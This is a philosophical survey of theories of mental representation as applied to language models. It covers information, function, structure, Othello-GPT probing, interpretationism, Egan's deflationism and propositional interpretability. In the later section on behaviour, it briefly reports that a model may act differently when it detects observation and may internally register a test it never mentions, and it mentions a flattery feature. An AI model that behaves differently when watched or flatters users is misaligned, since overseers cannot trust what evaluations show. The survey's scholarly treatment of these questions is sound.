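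The exploitation requirement is essential because matches are very common. In Williams's example, distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Williams divides exploitation into two parts. The system's processing must be causally sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and the match must help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. The match with the asteroids fails the second condition because the frog's success has nothing to do with them.

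The theory can count the cow at night as an error if putting the cow in the horse's place on the internal map leads the observer to do the wrong thing. But this depends on what the observer is supposed to do, and Williams, like Shea, uses the system's history to determine that. The theory also doesn't apply very naturally to a single feature. For the bridge feature to represent the bridge in this way, its relations to other features, such as ones for Alcatraz or other bridges, would have to mirror relations among the landmarks, and the model would have to rely on the relations between the features.

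There is some evidence of this kind for geography. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about the capital of Poland by adding a particular vector to its activations. Adding the same vector on other prompts shifted the model's output from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. Chen and colleagues moved two models' activations away from the correct latitude and longitude of a city, and the models got much worse at naming its country.

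Williams doesn't think that these results settle the matter. The model could be relying on a match between its activations and the statistics of how people use place names, which resemble the real geography. The two structures can differ. For example, "Australia" may appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", the capital. Williams suggests adjusting the activations to fit one structure better than the other and seeing which change helps the model more. Chen and colleagues tested only the real geography.

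According to conceptual role theories, a state's content depends on its role in reasoning. A state means "and" if the system moves from A and B to "A and B", and from "A and B" back to each part. For the observer in the field, the state means "horse" if it leads to conclusions such as "it can be ridden", and "horse or horse-like cow" if it leads only to conclusions that hold for both animals. To represent the bridge, the bridge feature would likewise need to lead the model to conclusions that fit the bridge, such as that it is in California, and not only to the words "Golden Gate".

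Explaining content by conceptual role works well for logical words, which don't refer to objects. For other concepts, Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent, so something else has to determine which one fits our world. A description of a fictional city can be as consistent as a description of San Francisco. They conclude that an account of content has to include causes and history as well as conceptual role.

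### Harding's tests and the Othello experiments

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns ideas common to many of these theories into three tests. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern can in principle misrepresent the property. In Harding's example, a language model might wrongly judge the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can be wrong about a part of speech. Harding regards the tests as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition.

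The best-known experiments to which these criteria can be applied involve Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was given as a list of moves, such as "E6", without the board or the rules.

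On new games, the model's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues then retrained it without games that used one particular opening move out of the four possible, which removed a quarter of all possible games. It still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on the full range of games, so it can't simply have memorised games from its training data.

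To test whether the model's activations contained information about the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from them. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. A probe with an extra layer was wrong on only 1.7%, but the same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% when the network had random weights.

The linear probes failed because the researchers had chosen the wrong concept. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead probed for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, against 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". The model plays both sides in turn, so its next move depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, even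 though black and white are the obvious categories for a person looking at the board.

Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting both illegal moves among the predictions and legal moves missing from them, there were on average 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square, with 0.10 errors compared with 2.72. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information.

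The altered activations don't match the game the model has received, and the model then favours moves that would be legal if they did. This is what we would expect if the activations misrepresented the board. However, the researchers caused this error, and one that arose without intervention would be stronger evidence. One could check the rare games in which the model chooses an illegal move without intervention, to see whether its activations encode a board on which that move would be legal.

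The disjunction problem also applies to Othello-GPT. Someone could say that the "mine" direction for square E6 represents only a very long list of move sequences, all those that leave E6 with a disc belonging to the player about to move, rather than the disc itself. Li and colleagues altered the activations to fit boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and the model still favoured the moves that would be legal on those boards, with an average error of just 0.06. Because no list of legal games corresponds to such a board, the board is the more natural content, although an opponent can still give a separate list for every square.

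Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the Othello model often works out the legal moves before the layer where all 64 squares can be read off correctly. It may be using simpler rules for nearly full boards. But changing the represented board state late in the game still changed the model's moves as expected, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model probably uses the board alongside some other method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that a linear probe can recover the board even from a model with one layer. Since board information seems easy to recover, evidence that a model uses it matters more than evidence that a probe can find it.

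Yetman requires a representation to carry information and be usable by the system, but doesn't require that it be able to misrepresent. On this account, a state is a representation if it carries information about a feature of the world or of the input, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Errors in a representation needn't cause failures, since a driver can get around Toronto with a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. But the map is still wrong about the side streets, so the example doesn't show that something could be a representation without being able to be wrong.

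Yetman argues mainly against the view that language models merely look up stored patterns, and Othello-GPT is one of two central cases. In the other, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that matched numerical colour codes to names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then shifted all the pairings systematically, so that each colour had the wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did just as well, at 36%, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. Stored pairs of codes and names can't explain this, since the shifted pairs are unlikely to have been in the training data. Yetman takes no position on whether such states represent the wider world or only features of text.

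### Whether training on text can reach the world

Unlike a list of Othello moves, which completely determines the board, text about San Francisco doesn't determine what the city is like. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate the difficulty with a thought experiment about a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable used by two people on separate islands to talk to each other. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replaces one of the speakers. It may give plausible replies to messages about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't know what the messages mean.

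Coelho Mollo and Millière call this puzzle, when applied to a network's activations, the vector grounding problem. Connecting a vector to other vectors, even vectors for images, doesn't explain how any of them is about the world. They think a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has a history that gives it the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that text connects a language model to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written, and a language model is connected to it in the same way. It is harder to show that a model's training history gives it a function that concerns the world, because predicting the next token is a task about text, and a model can do it well without getting anything right about uranium. However, developers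 usually train chatbots further on ratings from people who are told to favour true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the function of producing true statements, and that it misrepresents the world when it produces a false one. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone may be enough in a closed domain such as Othello.

Their theory surprisingly implies that CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, is a worse candidate for content about the world than a chatbot trained only on text. This is because nothing in CLIP's training rewards accuracy about the world.

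Williams uses an example to show how further training changes what counts as a mistake. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people had heard the news, a model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", since most people would still name it as the capital. A model trained to give true answers would be making a mistake if it gave the same answer.

Raters reward answers they believe are true, and they are sometimes wrong. The history of training therefore fits both "produce what is true" and "produce what looks true to a rater", just as the frog's history fits both "fly" and "food". A defender can reply that raters' beliefs mostly respond to the facts, so truth still helps explain what training kept. Even so, raters judge whole answers. Their ratings may give a chatbot the function of telling the truth about the Golden Gate Bridge without showing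 that feature 31,164,353 has any part in it. Williams makes a similar point about structure, that the task of the whole system doesn't settle which internal match the system exploits.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions from informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation. If they are right, models probably represent something, whichever of these theories is true. It is less clear what models represent, because the theories can assign different contents to the same state. For instance, the bridge feature could carry more information about a certain kind of text than about anything else, while its function is to help the model be right about a bridge.

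In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the best theory of content for neural networks may differ from those philosophers developed for animals, and that the contents may not match human concepts. They still expect any good theory to distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify the vehicles of content, and help predict what happens when researchers intervene on them.

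### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues from two premises that a language model's words have no literal meaning. The first is that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and the second is that language models don't have such intentions.

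Hattiangadi and Schoubye use ambiguous sentences to argue that meaning depends on the speaker's intentions. Whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what the speaker has in mind. Suppose the speaker means the animal, but everyone else can see a baseball bat in the window. Most people would judge that the speaker has said something false, even though the listeners would naturally take the sentence the other way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even an unambiguous word needs a speaker who intends to use one language and not another, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages.

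These intentions needn't be conscious. A speaker has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and it is enough that one of these concepts produced the word "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing similar. It breaks text into tokens that often aren't meaningful units, it assigns "bat" the same vector whatever the word means, and in training it learns only which tokens follow which. They argue that its outputs seem meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote them, much as they might read a sentence into an ant's trail in the sand.

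Several philosophers think that a language model's words can get their meaning from outside the model. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a speaker can refer to something with a word just by having picked the word up from a community that uses it. Someone whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is false can still refer to him by name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name takes an intention to keep its reference. As Saul Kripke observed, a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to talk about the emperor. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a name refers to the main causal source of the information that a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad, and that on this view a model that had learned mostly about a famous boxer of that name would refer to the boxer even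 when telling another Muhammad his credit score.

Lederman and Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier, whose copies are meaningful although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a copier preserves the meaning of its input, whereas a language model responds only to patterns that happen to accompany meaning. If people had written the same texts in a language with different meanings, training on text alone would plausibly have produced the same model. This is less plausible for training on ratings, because raters who understood the sentences differently would have judged different answers to be true.

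A model starts with the same vector each time the token "bat" appears, but later layers change that vector in response to the surrounding words. The features and probes discussed here mostly concern those later activations, which can differ between a sentence about caves and one about baseball. This weakens the point about "bat", because the model has different internal states that could serve as two concepts, though whether they do is a further question.

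The argument is also about outputs, and it doesn't automatically apply to internal states. If every state needed a further intention to give it meaning, human concepts would need one too, and those intentions would need others, without end. Hattiangadi and Schoubye avoid this regress by holding that concepts have content of their own. Something must then give concepts that content. If it is information, function, structure or conceptual role, a model's activations might have content too.

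Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit belief as internal units that correspond to the parts of some system and vary with the properties of those parts, and an implicit intention as a connection from such units to behaviour. Othello-GPT seems to fit this description. It has directions for each square that vary with the state of that square, and changing them changes the moves it produces. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that the directions correspond only to patterns in lists of moves, but correlations alone would not show this, because the directions correlate with both the board and those patterns.

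## Content that depends on the interpreter

Theories based on information, function or structure often leave more than one possible content for a state, such as "fly" and "food" for the frog. Some philosophers respond that content depends on an interpreter. Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of it includes. Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, thinks scientists attribute content to internal states because doing so is useful to them, and that the causal explanation doesn't need that content. Both views let people say that a model has the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge without requiring a special relation between the bridge and something inside the model.

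### Radical interpretation

In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how someone could work out what a person believes, wants and means without knowing any of these in advance. Davidson's interpreter has only the person's speech and other behaviour as evidence. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) explains that this evidence can't include detailed knowledge of the person's beliefs, so the interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together. If a stranger says "It's raining" on a dry, windy day, the stranger may have a false belief about the weather or may use "raining" to mean "windy". The interpreter looks for the combination of beliefs and meanings that makes the best sense of everything else the stranger says and does.

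Lewis (1974) gave the interpreter far more information. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, as well as his physical history and what would have happened in other circumstances. From these facts, the interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means, using principles that Lewis proposed. One is charity, which says that Karl should believe and want roughly what we would in his place. Another is rationality, so if Karl's arm goes up, the interpretation should give him beliefs and desires that make raising it sensible.

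For an interpretationist, these principles determine what a system believes, as well as providing a method for finding out. On this view, to have a belief is to be a system whose best interpretation includes that belief. An interpreter can still be wrong, by missing evidence or overlooking a better interpretation, but no further fact could show the best interpretation to be wrong.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) called his original statement of the problem of radical interpretation unduly individualistic, because it would be right only if Karl, the person being interpreted, were the only one of his kind. Taking account of others of the same kind is harder with a language model, because it isn't obvious whether they would be earlier versions of the model, other companies' models or the people who wrote its training text.

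### Dennett's stances and real patterns

Daniel Dennett treats interpretation mainly as a way of predicting what a system will do. He describes three stances an observer can take towards the system. In the physical stance, the observer predicts its behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. In the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it as having beliefs and desires and expects it to act rationally on them.

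*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates the stances with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off. Applying this rule to every cell predicts the grid perfectly, but slowly. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and other groups, called eaters, destroy them. An observer who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters takes the design stance, which is faster but riskier, because stray debris can break a glider. In principle, such parts could even form a general-purpose computer that plays chess, on a grid of about ten trillion cells. An observer who knew this could predict what the grid will do by working out a good chess move.

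Dennett argues that the patterns an observer uses in this way are real. His test is that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with some dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. With an efficient code, describing the bars takes a few bits, and recording which dots are flipped takes about 73 bits if 1% of them are, or about 730 if a quarter are. If half are flipped, recording the flips takes the full 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing. The test doesn't require anyone to have noticed the pattern. Dennett says astrology fails a practical version of the test, because people have got rich only by selling its patterns to others, not by betting on them.

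Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. Dennett disagrees, because many small processes can together produce rational behaviour even if none of them corresponds to a belief. He also thinks that beliefs would still have effects in that case. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the beliefs people form when they read it predict the size of the crowd better than the colour of the lettering does.

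Two real patterns can conflict. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman, Ella. Their interpretations agree on most of her beliefs and desires, and both predict her behaviour well, but they sometimes predict different things, even about whether she will kill herself. Each observer treats their own failed predictions as noise. Dennett thinks that if neither can improve their interpretation by studying these failures, no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believes. Davidson compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the conflict, since Fahrenheit and Celsius thermometers never lead to different predictions. Interpretations can still be plainly wrong. For example, someone might insist that Ella thought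 the gun was unloaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, but they would have to invent more and more odd beliefs to defend the claim.

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, draw on Dennett's approach to ask when it is reasonable for people to attribute understanding to language models, instead of whether the models "really" understand. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) argues that belief and desire are "shallow" concepts, which depend relatively little on how a system works inside, so the common objection that a model only predicts the next word doesn't rule them out. Dennett's test also doesn't depend on a system's history, so the accidental copy of Claude would have the same beliefs as Claude, if Claude has any.

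The implications for a single feature are less clear. Ella has beliefs because attributing them makes sense of what she does as a whole, but feature 31,164,353 doesn't act on beliefs and desires. The test for patterns still applies to its activity. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes that activity briefly, but with many exceptions when the feature is weakly active. A longer label that covers the other San Francisco landmarks would have fewer exceptions. Both labels could describe real patterns, and Dennett would leave the choice to whoever is using the label.

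### Egan's theory and gloss

Egan set out a different view in the book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), which is mainly about the sciences of the mind. Egan summarises the view in three claims in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. First, a mental state can count as a representation without standing in any special relation to what it is about. Second, its content is not essential to it, so the same kind of state could have had different content or none. Third, people always attribute content for some practical purpose.

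Egan's simplest example is a device that adds. A scientist maps its physical states to numbers so that whenever the inputs map to 2 and 3, the output maps to 5. Egan calls these numbers the device's mathematical content. They belong to the scientific theory because the mapping captures how the states cause one another. Similarly, a theory of early vision describes a mechanism that takes in the light intensity at each point of an image and computes how quickly the intensity changes across the image. The full theory also covers the algorithm and the neurons that carry it out. It also includes what Egan calls the ecological component, which consists of facts about the animal's normal surroundings, such as that the mechanism's output usually coincides with the edges of objects.

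A scientist who adds that the output *represents an edge* is giving what Egan calls a gloss, an informal characterisation that is not part of the theory. The gloss connects the mechanism to what the scientist wanted to explain, which is how the animal sees objects. It also lets the scientist count some outputs as mistakes. If something other than an edge produces the usual output, the theory already describes what happened and why, but the output is an error only under the gloss.

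The choice of gloss depends on the scientist's aims. Flies, food and small dark moving things all correlate with the frog's internal state. According to Egan, "fly" suits a study of the frog's place in its environment, "food" a study of how the mechanism helps it survive, and "small dark moving thing" a study of how the mechanism works. On this view, a full theory of the bridge feature would include the network's arithmetic, the feature's effects on the output, and its correlations with texts and pictures of the bridge. "Golden Gate Bridge" would be a gloss, and someone building a filter for travel advice might reasonably prefer "San Francisco landmark".

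Egan's separation may be easier to make for language models than for brains. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff doubts that neural activity implements the mathematical functions that scientists ascribe to it. Egan asked whether this argument was meant to apply to artificial systems too. In a language model, programmers specified the multiplications and additions, so the mathematical description is much less of an idealisation.

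Orlandi (2026), in a review of Frances Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing or that the answer depends on our interests. Egan, like Davidson, compares attributing a belief to measuring temperature. An object at 20°C doesn't contain the number 20, and someone who believes that it is raining needn't have anything in their head that means "it is raining". Orlandi replies that the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary, but the choice of which belief to attribute is not. A realist will also ask why attributing a belief about rain picks out the state that makes someone take an umbrella. One explanation is that the state represents rain. Egan can answer that the state's causes and effects are enough, but then Egan's theory has to explain behavior without appealing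 to content, and several critics doubt that it can.

### Whether the theory can do without content

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Oron Shagrir objects that the same simple electronic gate can compute two logical functions, depending on which voltage counts as 1.

| Voltages in | Voltage out | If high counts as 1 | If low counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
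| low, high | high | 0, 1 gives 1 | 1, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | high | 1, 0 gives 1 | 0, 1 gives 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high counts as 1, the gate computes OR, since the output is 1 when at least one input is. If low counts as 1, it computes AND. Suppose the gate controls a robot arm with two touch sensors. In one arrangement, touch produces a high voltage and the arm moves if either sensor is touched, which OR explains. In the other, touch produces a low voltage and the arm moves only if both are touched, which AND explains. Shagrir argues that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. If so, and if content is only a gloss, the computation is partly a gloss too.

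In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the arrangements differ causally, in how the gate responds to the voltages it receives, and that nobody needs to know what the voltages mean to predict what the arm will do. This seems right about the arm, but if the voltages explain everything, "OR" and "AND" may also be just convenient descriptions. Shagrir had warned that mathematical content would then be a gloss like any other. Dennett accepts a similar result. Two people could agree on everything a machine will do but describe it as different computers, and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett thinks the question of which computer it really is has no answer.

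In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies question whether scientists could identify the vehicles without content. On their account, neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with something like a cue or a stimulus, provisionally treat the activity as representing that thing, and then refine their ideas of both the activity and what it represents. In the process, neuroscientists may move from a single cell to a population of cells, or from the rate of firing to its timing. Because content guides the search throughout, Mace and Roskies think it is unstable to treat the vehicles as real and the content as merely useful.

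A provisional attribution of content can help scientists find a vehicle without being essential to it, and they can revise the attribution later. Researchers studying Othello-GPT did this when they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". The "mine" directions would still affect the model's moves if everyone stopped describing them as being about discs. On Egan's account in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, the ownership of a disc would be an objective determinant of content rather than content itself. The relation between such a determinant and the vehicle is part of the theory.

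The reply is less convincing when only interpretation picks out the vehicle. If a researcher chooses a sparse autoencoder's penalty because it splits activations into features that are easier to label, human purposes determine the vehicle as well as the content.

### Face cells and the role of content

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standards for including content in a scientific theory but argues that content sometimes meets them. The standards require scientists to distinguish states partly by their content, in such a way that a change in content would change what the system does or how it does it. They also require that something other than the scientists' purposes determine the content.

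Heemskerk's example is a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao of face recognition in macaques. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. They modelled a cell's response as a weighted sum of these numbers, the same operation that gives an activation's score along a direction in a language model. Cells in one brain area, ML/MF, responded mostly to shape, and cells in another, AM, mostly to appearance. Chang and Tsao could use the responses of about 200 cells to reconstruct the face a monkey was looking at. Both groups of cells compute the same kind of function, so Heemskerk argues that their content is what distinguishes them.

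One reply is that the cells differ mathematically because they have different weights. Heemskerk answers that nothing in the mathematics explains why a cell has the weights it does, and that without the connection to shape or appearance, we learn little from the weights about how a monkey recognises a face. Egan can put that connection in the ecological component. But many things correlate with a cell's activity, and most are irrelevant. Hands, for example, usually appear with faces but play no part in recognising them.

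Heemskerk narrows the list by asking what the rest of the system can detect and use. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons it feeds into can't register anything above 50. An experimenter can read the colour from the neuron, but the brain can't, so the neuron doesn't represent the difference for the brain. This constraint comes from the system, not from the experimenter's interests. The same question applies to probes of language models: can the rest of the model detect and use what the probe reads? Egan could accept all of this as further causal detail, and the remaining dispute would be over whether such details constitute content. In the face study, the researchers showed what *they* could decode from the cells, but it is still a hypothesis that the monkey's brain decodes it the same way.

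Heemskerk also concedes to Egan that describing these cells as representing faces is merely a gloss, since the study gives a precise technical definition of "shape" but not of "face". By that standard, "Golden Gate Bridge" is probably a gloss too, because Anthropic's team used an everyday phrase and didn't define in advance which properties of the bridge the feature was supposed to track.

### From concepts to beliefs

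In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that interpretability research should try to find a model's propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes such as belief or desire towards something that can be true or false. Finding concepts is not enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the full proposition doesn't tell us whether the model believes it, wants it to be true or is merely supposing it for the sake of argument.

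Chalmers proposes thought logging as a goal: a system that keeps a running list of a model's most important attitudes. While the model played chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. This is Lewis's problem with a computer program in place of Karl, except that researchers can inspect nearly everything about a network's structure and activity, whereas nobody could know every physical fact about Karl. Chalmers does not assume interpretationism. Information, function or role in reasoning might determine which attitudes go into the log. To avoid a dispute about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers allows "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. A thermostat has these if it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70.

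Existing tools fall well short of this. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers found where a model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and altered that part of the network so that the model put the tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as one would expect if its belief had changed. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". An interpreter could explain the travel advice by attributing a new belief to the model, but would then have trouble explaining this response. Sparse autoencoders mostly yield concepts, and sometimes fail to yield even those. For example, a feature that is active when the model flatters a user may reflect a tendency to flatter rather than the concept of flattery. Anthropic's verbalizer produces whole sentences, which are closer to a log, but some of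 their content is made up.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that even much better access to a model's internal states wouldn't be enough. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, meaning treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial without believing it. Both states guide action and fit with other things the lawyer accepts, so a probe trained to separate "true" from "false" statements could respond to either. Acceptance shifts with the stakes, while belief is supposed to follow the evidence, so the difference shows across situations. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to vary the evidence and the stakes separately, and to test models with different prompts, instructions, tools and conversation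 histories.

They compare this to research on electric fish. Scientists had studied the fish's nervous system by applying signals to its whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produce much more localised signals, and when they used those, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Observing the fish's behaviour helped them work out what to look for in its nervous system. Similarly, asking a wider range of questions in the Eiffel Tower experiment revealed that the edit had not produced an ordinary belief.

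This argument suits an interpretationist, since an attribution must make sense of behaviour across many situations. But behaviour is not sufficient evidence either. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may act differently when it detects that it is being observed, and in some of Anthropic's tests the verbalizer's explanations referred to a test that the model never mentioned. An interpreter who ignored these explanations would leave out evidence that Lewis's interpreter would have.

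Attributing beliefs can also change behaviour. Friedman and Duede discuss "mindshaping", the idea that people attribute attitudes to one another partly to hold each other to them. Someone who says she believes in punctuality can expect complaints when she is late. Egan makes a similar point in reply to Chirimuuta. In *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, Chirimuuta objects that deflating scientists' talk of representation is no reason to deflate the everyday practice of giving and asking for reasons, because scientific explanation was restricted to causes from the start. Egan responds in *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta* that the everyday practice involves both causes and reasons. People attribute beliefs to predict and explain behaviour, but also to judge whether it is rational, and the pressure of being judged makes the behaviour more predictable.

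### Describing, using and expressing

Interpretationism and Egan's account answer different questions from the expressive reading, though they can resemble it because both give the interpreter a role. For an interpretationist, "The model has the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge" describes the model, so someone can say it sincerely and be wrong. Egan explains how such an attribution is useful, for example in connecting a mechanism to an ability or counting some of its outputs as errors.

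On the expressive reading, someone who says that a model has a concept expresses a disposition to interpret the model as having it, without reporting that disposition or claiming that the best interpretation includes the concept. Someone who holds this reading can agree with Egan about every purpose that a gloss serves, since people have reason to be disposed towards useful interpretations. They can also agree with Dennett about which patterns are real.

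## Global expressivism about truth, reference and representation

The expressive reading of concept attributions borrows an idea from moral philosophy. Moral expressivists think a speaker uses "Stealing is wrong" to voice an attitude, such as disapproval of stealing, even though the sentence has the same grammar as "Stealing is common" and so seems to describe a property of stealing. On their view, the best explanation of what the speaker is doing doesn't involve a property of wrongness. The speaker voices the attitude without reporting it, as someone who says "ouch" voices pain without reporting it, so "Stealing is wrong" wouldn't be false just because the speaker secretly didn't mind stealing.

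Expressivism is attractive in ethics partly because it is hard to fit wrongness into the world that science describes. A complete physical description of a theft would include the thief's hand and the missing purse, but apparently not the wrongness of the act. Moral judgements also tend to move people to act, whereas learning that stealing is common may not. Both facts are unsurprising if moral judgements are attitudes.

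People still call moral sentences true or false, though, and they talk about moral beliefs. Simpson (2023), in *Should expressivists go global?*, explains that most expressivists now accept this way of talking. They agree that "Kindness is good" represents kindness as good in a loose, everyday sense, but they deny that saying so tells us much about how the sentence works. They think they don't need notions such as truth, reference or representation to explain why "good" means what it does, or what makes a thought the thought that stealing is wrong and not, say, that stealing is illegal.

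### From one area of language to all of it

Philosophers have defended similar views about probability, causation, knowledge and logic. Local expressivists hold that we can explain some areas of language and thought without representational notions, but not all. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, two of the best-known moral expressivists, are local expressivists, because they think talk about things like trees and tables does represent the world. Global expressivists hold that we can do without representational notions everywhere. Huw Price argues that local expressivism is unstable, and that anyone who accepts it should become a global expressivist.

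One of Price's arguments starts from minimalism about truth, the view that calling a sentence true adds nothing beyond asserting the sentence. On this view, all there is to know about truth is contained in statements of the form

"p" is true if and only if p.

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and "Stealing is wrong" is true if and only if stealing is wrong. The word "true" is still useful, because it lets people endorse statements without repeating them, as in "Everything the witness said is true". Minimalism suits moral expressivists because anyone willing to say that stealing is wrong can add "and that's true" without taking on a new commitment about what the world contains.

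But minimalism also makes it harder for Blackburn and Gibbard to say what is special about trees. If a descriptive sentence is just one that can be true, or that states a fact, then moral sentences are descriptive too. Simpson sets out Price's argument in roughly these steps:

1. If minimalism holds for every representational notion, we can explain all language and thought without such notions.
2. Local expressivists have to accept minimalism about every representational notion.
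3. So local expressivists have to accept global expressivism.

The first premise is true by definition, because Price calls a notion minimal if it plays no significant part in a mature theory of language and thought. This goes further than saying that "true" adds nothing to an assertion, but it is easy to see how the weaker claim might lead someone to the stronger one. Suppose someone says that people accept "Grass is green" because it is true. For a minimalist, this amounts to saying that they accept it because grass is green. The explanation may well involve the colour of the grass, but it no longer uses the notion of truth.

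The second premise needs more support. Local expressivists rely on minimalism to make sense of moral truth, and truth is closely tied to facts, belief and reference. A true sentence states a fact, someone who accepts it has a belief, and the names in it refer to things. It is difficult to be a minimalist about one of these notions and not the others.

### Simpson's objections

Simpson thinks the second premise is false, because minimalism doesn't spread to causal tracking. A thermometer tracks the temperature, since the temperature causes its reading. Trees also cause some uses of the word "tree", though in a more complicated way. Blackburn and Gibbard count this as representation, because it connects a word to what the word is about. Nobody can be a minimalist about it, since saying that "tree" tracks trees already gives part of a causal explanation of how people use the word. Similarly,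 light and eyesight still help explain why people accept "Grass is green", even when the explanation no longer mentions truth. Local expressivists can say that this makes the sentence descriptive, and that nothing similar connects "wrong" to wrongness.

Price could repair the argument by counting only very general notions as representational. Truth applies to declarative sentences about any subject, and reference applies to names of all kinds, but tracking holds for only some words. With tracking left out, the second premise is much more plausible. But the conclusion is then only that we can explain all language and thought without general notions like truth and reference. Blackburn and Gibbard can accept this and still hold that tracking explains "tree" but not "wrong", which is the difference they wanted to preserve. Simpson therefore thinks the repaired argument fails against them.

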